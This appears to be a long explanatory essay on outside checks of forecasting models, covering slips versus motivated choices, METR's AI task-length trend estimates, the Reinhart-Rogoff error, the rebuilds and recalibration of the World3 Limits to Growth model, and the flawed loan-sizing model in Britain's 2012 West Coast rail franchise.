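# Outside Checks on Forecasting Models: Rebuilding, Paid Review, Error Bounties and Adversarial Collaboration

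## What can be wrong with a forecasting model, and the ways to check one

A forecasting model is a set of equations or rules that turns input values into numbers about the future. Transport planners use such models to estimate what a railway will cost, epidemiologists to estimate how many people a disease will kill, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate when machines will reach a given level of ability. Most people who rely on the numbers never see the equations. The builder of a model makes dozens of small decisions, and some may be wrong, or convenient, without the builder noticing. So governments, funders and researchers have tried several ways of getting someone else to check the models.

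A model has parameters and a structure. The parameters are the input values the modeller sets, such as a growth rate. The structure is the model's equations, which determine what quantities it includes and how they affect one another.

An invented example has both. A city will need a new power line once demand for charging electric cars reaches eight times its present level, and it hires a consultant to estimate when that will happen. She assumes that demand doubles every 2 years. Growing eightfold takes three doublings (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8), so the answer is 6 years. As a formula:

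T = d × log₂(g)

Here d is the doubling time, g is the growth required, and the base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to g. The 2 years and the eightfold growth are parameters. The formula is the structure, and it assumes that the doubling time never changes. If each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, the same starting values would give 2 + 2.4 + 2.9, or about 7.3 years.

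The consultant doesn't know that the doubling time is 2 years. Modellers often handle this kind of uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws an input at random from a range, runs the model, records the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. If the consultant allows any doubling time between 2 and 4 years, all equally likely, her answers will spread evenly from 6 to 12 years. This shows her uncertainty better than a single date, though she chose the range too. The computer generates the random draws from a starting number called a seed, and the results can depend on which seed is used. Benureau and Rougier (2017), in *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate*, wrote a tiny program that takes ten random steps up or down, and found that seed 439 sends all ten steps up. Anyone who ran it only with that seed would badly misread how the program behaves, so researchers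 usually repeat a simulation with many seeds.

### Slips, judgements and motivated choices

Suppose the consultant's report prints the right formula, but in her code she typed "log", which in Python and several other programming languages means the natural logarithm. The natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.08, so the code multiplies 2 by 2.08 and gives about 4.2 years. The city would build its power line nearly two years early. The consultant would fix the line of code if someone showed it to her. A slip is a fault like this one, which the author would admit once shown it. Bugs, wrong units and text that misdescribes the code are all slips.

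The doubling time is a judgement, meaning a choice of parameter or structure that the evidence doesn't settle, so there is no line of code to correct. Perhaps the last few years of car sales suggest 2 years and a longer record suggests 3, which would make the answer 9 years. Real forecasters face similar choices. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete, published an update in January in which that length doubled every 89 days counting from 2024, every 131 days from 2023, and about every 196 days over the whole record since 2019. If the trend continued for two more years, the task length would grow by a factor of nearly 300 at the 89-day rate and about 13 at the 196-day rate.

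METR's numbers also contained a mistake, but it affected them less than METR's judgement calls did. For each AI system, METR fits an S-shaped curve of success rate against task length, measured as the time a human would need, and reads off the length at which the system succeeds half the time. In March, METR (2026) explained that its fitting procedure had included a term that penalised steep curves and so made every curve too shallow. Removing the term on 3 March lowered the results for recent systems by up to 20%. The same post examined choices that METR regards as reasonable either way. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the top performer, results varied by a factor of about 1.5 depending on the type of curve, and leaving out the tasks whose text is public cut the result from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

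The line between the two isn't perfectly sharp, even here. Statisticians often add penalty terms on purpose, and the March post found that pulling every system's slope toward the average slope improved predictions. METR had no good reason to pull slopes toward zero, as its penalty did, but the penalty counts as a slip largely because METR was willing to call it one.

A well-known economics paper mixes the two. It estimated a historical average, not a forecast, but its faults are the same in kind. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard reported in 2010 that countries with public debt above 90% of national income had seen their economies shrink by 0.1% a year on average. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, went through the same data and got growth of 2.2%. They objected to a spreadsheet formula that skipped five countries,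 the exclusion of some available data, and a weighting that counted each country equally regardless of how many years it had spent above the 90% line. In a correction note, Reinhart and Rogoff thanked their critics for finding the spreadsheet error and described the other two charges as things the critics "assert". The critics estimated that the spreadsheet error accounted for only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points between the two results. The New Statesman called the spreadsheet error "the most painful, albeit the least important" of the faults, which seems right.

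A judgement becomes a motivated choice when the modeller bends it, knowingly or not, toward a result that the modeller or the sponsor wants. Modellers have plenty of room to do this because many of their decisions have several justifiable answers. Researchers call these decisions "modeler degrees of freedom", and *Multi-Model Probabilistic Programming* (2022) says a modeller can tune them "intentionally or not". *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), a paper on auditing models, includes a warning that "judicious fiddling" can get almost any desired behaviour out of a model with many free choices, often while its structure and parameter values stay plausible.

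But the opportunity to bend a result is not evidence that anyone did. Honest analysts disagree a lot, and often nobody can say why. In many-analyst studies, independent teams work on the same research question, and the organisers then look for the choices that made the results differ. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises one such study, by Breznau and colleagues (2022), in which the choices the organisers could identify explained 2.6% of the variation in results and 95.2% stayed unexplained. A forecast might therefore differ from all the others without anyone having bent it, and a critic needs further evidence to call a choice motivated.

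A forecasting model's errors can mostly run in one direction. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared estimated with actual construction costs for 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of them, the average overrun was 28%, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. They reasoned that honest mistakes would run in both directions, and that forecasters who were merely optimistic would have learned by now. They concluded that lying best explains the pattern, but acknowledged that they had not finally proved it.

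Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that the first step of this reasoning fails. If ten roads would each cost 100 million, honest estimators might put five of them at 80 million and five at 120 million, so that their errors average out to zero. A government with money for five roads builds the five that look cheap, and every one of them overruns by 25%. Nobody finds out that the other five would have come in under their estimates. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that whenever a noisy forecast influences which projects go ahead, the chosen projects will disappoint on average, and that stricter selection makes the disappointment larger. This also weakens the point about 70 years without learning, since the effect persists for as long as estimates stay noisy, even if the estimators are honest. Eliasson and Fosgerau say there is substantial evidence of deception,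 but argue that one-sided errors alone can't establish it.

Inputs that somebody adjusted after seeing the result are much better evidence. Flyvbjerg and colleagues draw on interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs with officials, consultants and planners in American public transport. One planner admitted that he had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated costs and raised its passenger forecasts to satisfy a local elected official who wanted the project started. Unlike the 258 cost overruns, this account shows a changed input and a person who needed it changed. Wachs's sample was small, though, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

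A result the sponsor needed is the weakest sign of a motivated choice when it stands alone, because sponsors sometimes need things that are true. Suppose a consultant is paid by the firm that would build the city's power line, and the firm wants a date within seven years. If she tried a doubling time of 3 years, got a date 9 years away, and then settled on 2, she made a motivated choice. If she chose 2 from the sales record before running the model, she made an ordinary judgement. The firm gets the date it wanted in both cases, and the published report could be word for word the same.

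Modellers can bend results even without a sponsor. The lecture slides *Blind Analyses* quote the physicist Dunnington, who measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass in the 1930s. He warned that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value", for instance by seeking out corrections that shift a result in the desired direction. To guard against this, he used a rough value of 340 degrees for one angle in his formula, and measured the true angle and put it in only after he had finished the rest of the analysis. Physicists call this blind analysis. Stanford News (2015) reported that Robert MacCoun, a social psychologist, and Saul Perlmutter, a Nobel laureate in physics, had urged other fields to adopt it. The consultant could have applied it by writing down her doubling time, with reasons, before she ran the code.

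### How deep a check goes

The shallowest check is to read the report or the code. Someone who reads only the consultant's report sees a correct formula and a date, and would have to do the calculation by hand to notice that three doublings of 2 years each take 6 years, not 4.2. Someone who reads the code might spot the wrong logarithm if the code is short.

Re-running means executing the author's own code to see whether it gives the published result. Here it gives 4.2 again. The checker now knows that the published number came from this code, but not whether the code is right. Getting the same result from the same code can be hard. Benureau and Rougier ran their ten-step program with the same seed under Python 3.2 and Python 3.3 and got two different random walks, because Python's random number generator had changed between the two versions.

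Rebuilding means writing the model again from its published description. A checker who codes the printed formula gets 6 years instead of 4.2 and looks for the reason. Rougier, Hinsen, Alexandre and colleagues (2017) argue in *Sustainable computational science* that when two independent versions agree, serious mistakes in either are unlikely. Agreement means less when the versions aren't independent. In *Implementing parallel spreadsheet models for health policy decisions*, a single programmer built several versions of one health model so that discrepancies would expose errors. The programmer found discrepancies, but the researchers noted that one person working alone may repeat the same error in each version. The consultant might likewise type "log" again if she rebuilt her own model.

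Rebuilding also depends on the model's description, and descriptions leave things out. Benureau and Rougier summarized their program as a journal article would, then listed the gaps in the summary. It omitted the starting position and didn't specify whether a draw of exactly zero counts as a step up or down. Two widely used software libraries also interpret the same seed differently. Larger models are harder to rebuild. *The Practice of Ensuring Repeatable and Reproducible Computational Models* (2021) cites a survey in which more than half of published models of physiological processes were essentially irreproducible. When a rebuild fails, the checker needs the original code to find out whose mistake caused it. Herndon and colleagues could not reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's debt figures at first, and found out why only after the two sent them the working spreadsheet.

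A perfect rebuild reproduces the author's assumptions too. The checker who got 6 years used a doubling time of 2 years because the report used 2. Testing the author's judgement means changing the assumptions, which modellers call sensitivity analysis. Raising the doubling time from 2 years to 3 adds 3 years to the answer, while raising the required growth from eightfold to tenfold adds only about eight months, so an argument about the power line should focus on the doubling time. A more thorough version, the "multiverse" analysis, runs every defensible combination of choices and reports the whole spread of results. Neither method can show which value is correct or why the modeller chose hers, but both show which assumptions someone who wanted a particular answer would gain most by distorting.

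Comparison with data can sometimes settle the matter. After two years, charging demand would be 2 times its starting level with a 2-year doubling time and about 1.6 times with a 3-year one, a difference the city could measure. If the city can't wait, it can fit the model to the older years only and check how well it predicts the recent ones. METR did something similar with its curves, withholding one family of related tasks at a time. The version that gave every AI system the same slope predicted the withheld tasks best, and it also put Opus 4.6 lower than METR's standard curve did. But data would be slow to reveal the consultant's mistake. Even if demand doubled every 2 years as she assumed, the mistake would show up only after 4.2 years, when demand had grown a little over fourfold instead of eightfold.

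### The terms on which people check

Forecasting models can be checked in several ways. Some organisations, such as the British government, require quality assurance of their own models before relying on them. Academics rebuild published models on their own initiative. In a commissioned review, the author or funder requests a critique and often pays for it. Outside critics publish critiques without being asked. An error bounty pays for each error found, usually more for a serious one. A prize rewards the strongest arguments that a forecast, or its funder's view, is mistaken. A red team is a group assigned to attack a piece of work. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree settle terms in advance, then work together to find what divides them and what evidence would resolve it. In every case, a checker needs a reason to look for faults, the competence to find them and enough influence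 to get them corrected.

*Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) recommends "sensitivity auditing", which extends sensitivity analysis to the motives, power relations and hidden assumptions behind a model. It suggests that journals and agencies ask modellers about purpose and funding as well as equations.

The first things to establish about a check are who chose the checker and who paid, since an author who picks her own reviewer may pick a gentle one, and a reviewer who hopes for more work may go easy on the author. The next is whether the checker had only the report or also the code, the data and some record of earlier runs. Without a record of earlier runs, a checker can rarely show that anyone adjusted an input after seeing the answer. The third is what the checker found, and whether the problems were slips or matters of judgement. The last is what changed, above all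 how far the headline number moved. Correcting the logarithm moves the consultant's date from 4.2 years to 6, and she will welcome that correction. Moving it from 6 to 9 means persuading her, and perhaps her client, about the doubling time.

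## World3, the Limits to Growth model, rebuilt from its documentation

World3 is a computer model of the world's population, economy and environment from 1900 to 2100. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built it in the early 1970s for the Club of Rome, an informal group of intellectuals and business leaders, and presented the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The book has sold about 10 million copies. Its best-known graph shows industry, food and population rising and then collapsing in the twenty-first century. Critics attacked the model immediately, and programmers have kept rebuilding it in new languages, so its history helps show which disputes about a model can be settled by rebuilding it.

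### How the model works

World3 grew out of the work of Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had moved from automatic control to the study of companies and cities. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (Hayes, 2012) describes how Forrester sketched a model of the whole world on the flight home from a Club of Rome meeting in 1970. That sketch became World2, which Forrester continued to work on independently while his former student Dennis Meadows assembled a team to build a larger version, World3, for the Club.

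Models in this style consist of stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, such as the number of people or the amount of farmland, and a flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves it. The program moves forward in small steps of time and updates each stock at every step:

new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

If the world has 4 billion people, 120 million births a year and 50 million deaths, a one-year step gives 4.07 billion people. The flows also depend on the stocks. More people have more children, and more factories produce more of the goods needed to build factories, so population and industry both tend to grow exponentially. Other feedback loops hold growth back, because farmland is limited, pollution cuts harvests and shortens lives, and the stock of non-renewable resources can only fall.

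The model has five sectors (population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution) and 12 stocks. The program also has to keep track of delayed effects, such as pollution that does its damage about 20 years after its release. *The World3 model revisited in Python*, the documentation of a 2021 rebuild called PyWorld3, puts the number of values needed to describe the state of the simulated world at 29, including the delays.

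The team used its best estimates as inputs for the "standard run". Resources run very low before the middle of the twenty-first century, industrial output falls, and farms lose the investment that industry had supplied. Then food runs short and the death rate rises. When the team doubled the initial stock of resources, industry grew for longer, and a pollution crisis caused the collapse a few decades later than in the standard run. The 1972 book presented 12 scenarios. In one, the "stabilized world", population and production level off without a collapse.

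### What the team published, and when

The 1972 book contained no equations. Wolfram's *World3*, the documentation of a later version in the modelling language Modelica, contrasts this with Forrester's book, which had listed all of World2. World3 was much bigger, and Meadows wanted as many readers as possible, so he left the mathematics out. Readers could look at the curves and dispute the assumptions as described, but couldn't recalculate anything.

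In 1974 the team published the model in a 637-page technical report, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*. The report included the full program, written in DYNAMO, a language Forrester's group had developed for such models. Anyone with a computer could then type the model in, run it and change it, but few did, at least at first. According to a guess in Wolfram's documentation, the report sold no more than a few hundred copies, while the popular book sold millions. The team included a CD with the 30-year edition of 2004, so readers could run an updated version of World3 in STELLA, a commercial modelling package, without typing it in.

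The team kept working on the model after *The Limits to Growth* came out in 1972, and the version in the 1974 technical report has different parameter values and a slightly different structure. PyWorld3 follows the technical report, so its standard run differs slightly from the one in the book. A perfect rebuild from the 1974 listing therefore shows that the 1974 program produces the 1974 graphs, but not whether the team made a mistake in producing the graphs in the book, which 10 million people bought.

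### The first critics

Hayes considers *Models of doom* (Cole and colleagues, 1973) the most carefully argued of the early rebuttals. The critique came from the Science Policy Research Unit of the University of Sussex in England and was longer than the book it evaluated. The Sussex group thought human ingenuity could push back limits that the MIT team treated as firm. Many economists made the related objection that World3 leaves out the effect of prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it, look for more of it or find a substitute.

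The Sussex book also carried a reply from the MIT authors, which was fair to readers. But the book came out a year before the technical report, so readers had no published program they could use to check which side had described World3 correctly.

In a 1976 paper, Vermeulen and de Jongh then tested how much the results depended on the inputs. According to *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013), they found some parameters so sensitive that someone had to tune them to get the published results. If the MIT team adjusted inputs until a collapse appeared, that would be a clear case of motivated choice. But modellers also tune parameters to make a simulation match the historical record, and the first seventy years World3 simulated were already history when it was built. Only a record of the team's earlier runs could show which kind of tuning this was.

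Wil Thissen made the most thorough early study of World3 while working on a doctorate at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, in a group that studied both Forrester's and Meadows's models. In *Investigations into the World3 Model*, Thissen (1976) analyzed the final version one sector at a time. He concluded that the capital and resource sector leads the rest, and that only a few of that sector's assumptions produce the pattern of growth followed by decline. Someone who doubted the collapse could therefore examine those few assumptions instead of all of the model's roughly 150 equations.

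Two years later, in the same series of papers, Thissen (1978) studied the whole model and reported two findings that the MIT team hadn't publicised. The largest population and food supply that World3 can sustain are much lower than the team's assumptions about each quantity suggest, mainly because pollution cuts food production. He also showed that a much simpler and less far-reaching policy than the one the team recommended would go a long way towards stabilising the model. Because Thissen used the team's own equations, even someone who fully accepted World3 had reason to doubt the team's advice. In another paper that year, *Population in the Club of Rome's World3 Model*, he said he was analysing the population sector to explain how it worked, not to criticise its assumptions.

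The MIT team's standing reply to critics was that the curves show "behavior modes", such as overshoot followed by collapse, rather than predictions, and that the exact date or height of a peak doesn't matter much. The 1992 and 2004 revisions of the book repeated its conclusions and made only subtle changes to the model. Hayes finds the behavior-mode defence hard to square with the 1972 book, where the team wrote that on present trends the limits "will be reached sometime in the next one hundred years". Forrester also told a committee of the US Congress that slowing investment in industry and food production would be a way to slow population growth, advice that needs more support than a behavior mode can give.

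Still, part of the reply has held up. Heath and colleagues (2019) ran a Monte Carlo analysis of the uncertainty in the model's input data. Population in a typical run differed from the average by roughly two-fifths (a normalised standard deviation of 0.43), but the general trends stayed predictable. Input error therefore weakens claims about when the peak will come and how high it will be much more than the claim that there will be a peak. However, the analysis did not vary the equations, and Thissen had traced the peak to a few assumptions in one sector.

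### Rebuilding it

Hayes rebuilt World3 because he felt he still didn't understand it after writing about it twenty years earlier. He translated the 1974 DYNAMO listing line by line into JavaScript. A DYNAMO program lists relationships, and the DYNAMO software works out the order in which to calculate them. Anyone translating the program into a language like JavaScript has to work out that order themselves, because levels depend on flows and flows depend on levels.

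By his count, 33 of the model's 150 or so equations describe its 12 stocks and 21 flows. Bookkeeping constrains these equations, since population, for example, can change only through births and deaths. The rest are auxiliary equations, which carry information from one part of the model to another and can take almost any form. They account for most of the model's more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

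In World3, life expectancy depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding, and the team had to decide how to combine the four. Losing all health services would remove only one contribution if the effects were added, but would drive life expectancy to zero if they were multiplied. The team multiplied them and limited the result to between 20 and 80 years. The model also switches from one table of health effects to another in 1940, which causes a visible jump in the life expectancy curve. Hayes points out that the model's foundations contain many such decisions, which a reader of the 1972 book had no way of seeing, though he doesn't call any of them wrong.

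*World3 in Modelica* (Cellier, 2008) presented the Modelica version, which translates the 2004 edition equation by equation from the STELLA program. Meadows sent the program on a CD. It had no comments, so the translator relied mainly on its long variable names to work out what each equation meant. Wolfram's documentation includes the translator's hope that he "didn't goof up too badly". To reproduce the book's scenarios, he also needed information about their settings from Jørgen Randers, another of the original authors.

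PyWorld3 takes its equations from the 1974 report, and its developer laid the new curves over the original printed graphs. Baucher's *Pydynamo*, a project from an internship at a French laboratory, instead uses functions that convert DYNAMO code into Python. This is closer to re-running the original program than to rebuilding it, but automatic conversion reduces the risk of mistyping a constant.

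The most complete rebuild is *WorldDynamics.jl* (Crescenzi, Natale and colleagues, 2024), a package in the Julia language that reproduces all the figures in the books describing World1, World2 and World3. The team also wanted to address a problem that extends beyond World3. Modellers often publish their equations but run them in proprietary software, so outsiders cannot inspect the code that solves them. The team converted the model into continuous differential equations and solved those, instead of copying its step-by-step arithmetic.

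The most interesting mismatch in any of the rebuilds is that the Julia curves wobble in places where the book's curves are smooth. In the post that announced the package, *[ANN] WorldDynamics.jl*, the developers attribute this to the book's five-year intervals, which hide oscillations that a continuous solution shows. If they are right, nobody made a mistake, and the printed curves are smooth partly because of how the MIT team calculated or plotted them. A line-by-line translation could easily have reproduced the smooth curves without revealing this.

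Otherwise the matches are close. PyWorld3's documentation describes its output as comparing well with the original print. In *World3 model implementations*, uablrek, an independent user who tried several versions, called PyWorld3's agreement with the original graphs perfect. But these matches were judged by eye against a printed chart from the 1970s, and a small error in one of 400 constants could shift a curve by less than the thickness of a line. Neither Hayes nor Crescenzi and colleagues report a coding error in the original. The errors on record are the rebuilders' own. The release notes for WorldDynamics.jl mention one that its developers had to fix in one of their figures.

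The rebuilds are also less independent than their number suggests. Baucher borrowed functions from PyWorld3 and relied on its developer's explanations, and the 2023 recalibration described below runs on an updated copy of PyWorld3. Most of the rest derive from the 1974 listing or the STELLA program. If the MIT team had typed 0.02 into the program where its own evidence pointed to 0.2, every faithful copy would contain 0.02. The rebuilds' agreement is therefore good evidence that people have transcribed World3 correctly, but weaker evidence that the MIT team programmed what it intended.

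World3 is easier to rebuild than most models because the team printed the program, with every table and starting value, beside graphs that a rebuilder can compare with new output. A description in words would have left far more to guess, as Benureau and Rougier found even with a program of a few lines. Later modellers could improve on the 1974 report by also publishing the output as numbers, the settings for every scenario and comments explaining each constant. They would also have to keep all of it available. When uablrek looked for World3 programs, the links to the Modelica version seemed broken, and the recalibration's code printed no graphs until he added a line.

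### Refitting it to fifty years of data

By the 2000s, enough time had passed to compare World3's simulations with what had happened. In studies published in 2008 and 2012, Graham Turner found that the standard run fitted the historical data best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared newer data with four scenarios from the 2004 edition and found that the runs with doubled resources and very rapid technical progress matched most closely. Turner and Herrington used different versions of the model and somewhat different measures. Their results also point to different causes of collapse, a lack of resources in the standard run and pollution in the doubled-resources run.

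Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) went further in *Recalibration of limits to growth* and changed the model's inputs. They updated PyWorld3 to the 2004 edition with the help of the original CD, which a professor in Regensburg supplied. They then collected eight series of real-world data, one for each main quantity in the model. For population, they used the number of people. The model's "pollution" covers everything from pesticides to nuclear waste, so they used carbon dioxide in the air as a stand-in. For non-renewable resources, they used fossil fuel consumption.

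They then measured how far the model strayed from each series:

gap = √( average of (model − data)² ) ÷ average of data

A gap of zero would mean a perfect match. Dividing by the average puts people, calories and tonnes on a common scale. They averaged the eight gaps into one score, weighting each by how much they trusted the data, with population given twice the weight of pollution. For five of the eight series, the units in the model didn't match those in the data, so they compared yearly percentage changes instead of levels.

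A search program fitted the model by adjusting 35 parameters. It tried 60 steps for each, between half and one and a half times its starting value, and kept the single change that lowered the score the most. It then repeated the process from the new position, narrowing the range around the best value or widening it when the best value lay at the edge. The score improved by 18%, falling from 0.3318 for the standard run to 0.2719. The refitted model still showed a collapse, but food and population peaked slightly higher and a few years later, and pollution peaked about 50 years later. Resource depletion caused the world's decline, which began between 2024 and 2030.

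Some of the fitted values look doubtful. The share of working-age people who work came out at 1.02, or 102%, and the delay before pollution does its damage rose from 20 years to 116. Three of the eight series fit worse than in the standard run, and for human welfare the gap doubled. The paper's table lists the starting value for the average lifetime of industrial capital as 2 years, and the fit raised it to 15.24. With a 2-year lifetime, about half the world's factories and machines would wear out every year, and it is hard to see how industry could have grown through the twentieth century in the standard run. The 2 looks like an error in either the table or the code. If it was in the code, the search program may simply have corrected it, and one of the three parameter changes highlighted in the abstract would not be evidence about the world.

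Rebuilding a model tests whether its equations produce the published curves from the original inputs, while refitting tests whether any set of inputs makes the same equations follow history. A model with a bad structure can pass both tests. A good fit is easy to get with 35 adjustable numbers and eight fairly smooth series, and the fitting can hide a coding error that a rebuilder would have caught.

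The fit also couldn't settle the most disputed input, the initial stock of non-renewable resources. Nebel and colleagues write that the true amount is unknown and probably always will be. When they started the search from the standard run's value, it ended slightly below that value. When they started from double, it ended between the two starting values, with a slightly better score. They acknowledge that a search like theirs can get stuck at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues, who had earlier calibrated the model to data from 1995 to 2012, likewise noted in *Understanding Global Systems Today* (2015) that its assumptions about resources and persistent pollution can't easily be checked against the available data.

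More data of the same kind won't help much to distinguish the model's scenarios, because they are similar over most of the period already observed. In Nebel and colleagues' scoring, the standard run and the doubled-resources run differ by only 0.0156 after fifty years, although the first collapses from resource depletion and the second from pollution. The researchers also warn that World3's relationships hold only while the curves are rising, since a collapsing society would reorganise itself. A later blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, adds recent figures for motor vehicle production to their chart, but car output can fall for many reasons unrelated to resource depletion.

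### Whether anyone tested the judgements

The argument over World3 was never mainly about arithmetic. It was about whether resources are fixed in any sense that matters, and about how fast technology improves. A simplified calculation shows why the pace of improvement matters more than the size of the stock. Suppose the world uses 1 unit of a resource this year, has S units left, and increases its use at a rate g each year. The stock lasts for

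T = ln(1 + g × S) ÷ g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With 100 units left and use growing at 4% a year, it lasts about 40 years. Doubling the stock to 200 units extends this to only 55. This is roughly the effect in World3, where doubling the resources moves the decline from around 2030 to around 2050 (and changes its cause).

If the stock stays at 100 units but technology cuts the resources needed for each unit of output by 2% a year, use grows at 2% instead of 4%. The stock then lasts 55 years, as long as a doubled stock would last with use growing at 4%. If technology cuts the need by 6% a year, use shrinks by 2% a year, and the world never uses more than half the stock. No finite stock survives exponential growth in use for very long, but if technology improves fast enough, the size of the stock hardly matters. The outcome therefore depends on whether such rates can continue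 for a century, which we can't determine from the 1974 listing or from fifty years of population figures.

The MIT team did run scenarios with better technology. In the one with very rapid progress on pollution, crop yields and resource efficiency, the collapse moves to the end of the simulated period, but some curves still drop steeply there. The team could fairly say it had tested its critics' idea and found that technology delays the collapse, though the critics could answer that the team had also chosen how much the technology costs and how long it takes to work. Some critics thought the delays in the model's feedback loops were too long. Nebel and colleagues' fit shortened some, such as the time people take to notice a food shortage, and lengthened others, such as the pollution delay, so it doesn't favour either side.

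The rebuilders mostly confirmed World3's arithmetic, which was all they were trying to do. They had volunteered, using their own money or ordinary research funds, and nobody had asked them to do more. Those who changed the model came closest to examining the judgements built into it. Thissen found the few assumptions that produce the decline, and Vermeulen and de Jongh found the inputs on which the published curves depended. Hayes came near to this by translating every line of the model. Afterwards he trusted its predictions no more than before, and called it "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument". He reached that view by working through the team's choices one at a time, not by finding an error.

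Modern rebuilds make such experiments easy. The tutorial for the Julia package WorldDynamics doubles the world's resources in a few lines of code, and a sceptic can change the tables that govern farming just as easily. Adding prices is harder because it requires writing and defending new equations. When the developers announced the package, a reader objected that the forecasts had proved too pessimistic because the model has no price feedback. One of the developers answered that they had begun with World3 for historical reasons and because it was still influential. They hoped people would eventually use the package to compare World3 with models such as DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model, which includes an economy.

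## The West Coast rail franchise and model checking in the British government

In 2012 the British government used a forecasting model to help decide how much money two companies must put at risk to run trains between London and Scotland, and its estimates were far too low. The Department for Transport announced a winner in August and cancelled the competition seven weeks later. The government then counted the models it relied on and wrote rules for checking them.

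### The loan that bidders had to promise

Private companies have run most British passenger trains since the 1990s under contracts called franchises. According to *The Laidlaw Inquiry* (Laidlaw, 2012), the operator keeps the ticket money and promises the department a fixed payment each year, which it calculates in advance as expected revenue minus expected costs and a profit margin. An operator that expects £1,000 million in revenue and £700 million in costs, and wants £50 million in profit, promises to pay £250 million. If revenue is then 10% lower than expected, the operator has £900 million to cover £950 million of costs and payments, since most of its costs are fixed.

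An operator that keeps losing money can fail. Its owners set it up as a separate company with little capital, so the department can't easily recover money from them. National Express's franchise on the East Coast line had already collapsed. The danger was greater on the West Coast because the new franchise would last more than 13 years, compared with the typical seven. This was also the first competition in which the department ranked bids by the payments they promised without adjusting for risk, so a company could win by promising more than it could pay.

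The department's main protection was the subordinated loan facility, a sum that the operator's owners would commit to lend the operator, backed by an outside guarantee. "Subordinated" means that the owners are repaid only after other creditors. Riskier bids required larger loans, so owners who made an implausible promise would have more to lose. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament and is independent of the government, gives another reason for the loan in *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012). An operator may earn good profits for years before its revenue falls short of an optimistic forecast, and by then it loses little by defaulting.

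### A model built for another purpose

The new contract also adjusted the operator's payments up or down with national income (GDP), so that the operator would not bear the full cost of a recession. To design this adjustment, analysts at the Department for Transport built the GDP Resilience Model, which contained 500 possible paths for the economy. Around January 2012 officials decided to use the model to set the size of the loans too. The department's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), the final report of the investigation that followed, could not establish exactly when they made this decision or who approved it. The NAO found that the model received no extra checks before officials used it for the loans.

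The department told bidders in February that it would size the loans as follows:

1. Officials and the department's technical advisers, the engineering firm Atkins, would adjust each bidder's revenue and costs to levels they considered realistic.
2. Officials would run the adjusted figures through the model's 500 economic paths and count how often the operator failed.
3. If it failed in more than an acceptable share of them, officials would add a loan and run the model again, raising the loan until the share was low enough.

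Internally, the acceptable share was 4.4%, or 22 of the 500 paths. A bidder that already met it would need no loan.

The bidders never received the model. Officials had built it for internal use and feared that bidders would challenge its assumptions, so they sent out a one-page table, the "Ready Reckoner", marked as illustrative. The table showed that a bidder expecting a 5% profit margin could absorb between £70 million and £160 million of downward adjustments before it needed a loan. Beyond that, the loan would be 60% of the adjustments. Virgin, which had run the line since 1997, pressed for more. According to its note of a conversation in March, an official effectively admitted the model was "very basic and would be open to challenge". This is only Virgin's account, but in the same month a board of officials read in a paper that the department had no tool it felt able to share. The board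 accepted the risk of a legal challenge and withheld the model.

### What was wrong with the numbers

The accountants Ernst & Young examined the model for the inquiry, and their most straightforward finding was that officials had made an error over inflation. Officials entered sums in each future year's prices. The model converted these to 2010 prices, ran the 500 paths and gave its answers in those prices, but officials read the answers as if they were in the future year's prices.

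Suppose an operator would run £100 million short in 2025, and prices rise by 3% a year. In 2010 prices, the shortfall is £64 million. If an official doesn't adjust that figure for inflation and asks the owners for a loan of £64 million, the operator will still be £36 million short in 2025. Laidlaw's final report puts the understatement at "nearly 50%" in one place and at "a factor of approximately 50%" in another, so it's unclear whether the correct loans were about twice as large or about 50% larger. The error was also larger the later the operator was likely to fail, because more years of inflation were left out.

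This was a slip. The department made a second mistake that was partly a slip and partly a judgement, and it concerned how strongly rail revenue follows the economy. Modellers describe the link with a number called an elasticity:

new revenue = old revenue × (new GDP per head ÷ old GDP per head)^e

A 5% fall in GDP per head cuts revenue by 6.9% if e is 1.4 and by 8.8% if e is 1.8. The West Coast line took £720 million in 2009–10, so the loss would be about £50 million or £64 million a year.

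Both values came from the *Passenger Demand Forecasting Handbook*, a reference work for estimating rail demand. According to the appendices, which the Department for Transport published as *The Laidlaw Inquiry Report*, version 4.1 of the handbook gave an average of 1.8 and was the department's official guidance during the competition. The department did not adopt version 5, which gave 1.4, until August 2012. The department used 1.8 to adjust the bidders' revenue forecasts but 1.4 to run the GDP Resilience Model.

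The model used 1.4 twice, once for the revenue an operator would lose in a recession and once for the compensation it would receive, so the compensation formula matched passengers' behavior in the simulated recessions. If real passengers responded at 1.8, revenue would fall further than the formula allowed for, and the operator would bear the difference. Ernst & Young estimated that using 1.8 would have raised some loans to two or three times the amounts the department asked for. With the loans the department set, operators might have failed in about 30% of the economic paths, or roughly 150 of the 500 instead of 22.

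Choosing 1.4 was perhaps a good judgement, since the newer handbook supported it. Using 1.8 for the forecasts and 1.4 for the test was much harder to justify. Other things being equal, the combination also favoured small loans, because a higher elasticity increases the operator's forecast revenue when the economy grows and a lower one reduces the revenue lost in a recession.

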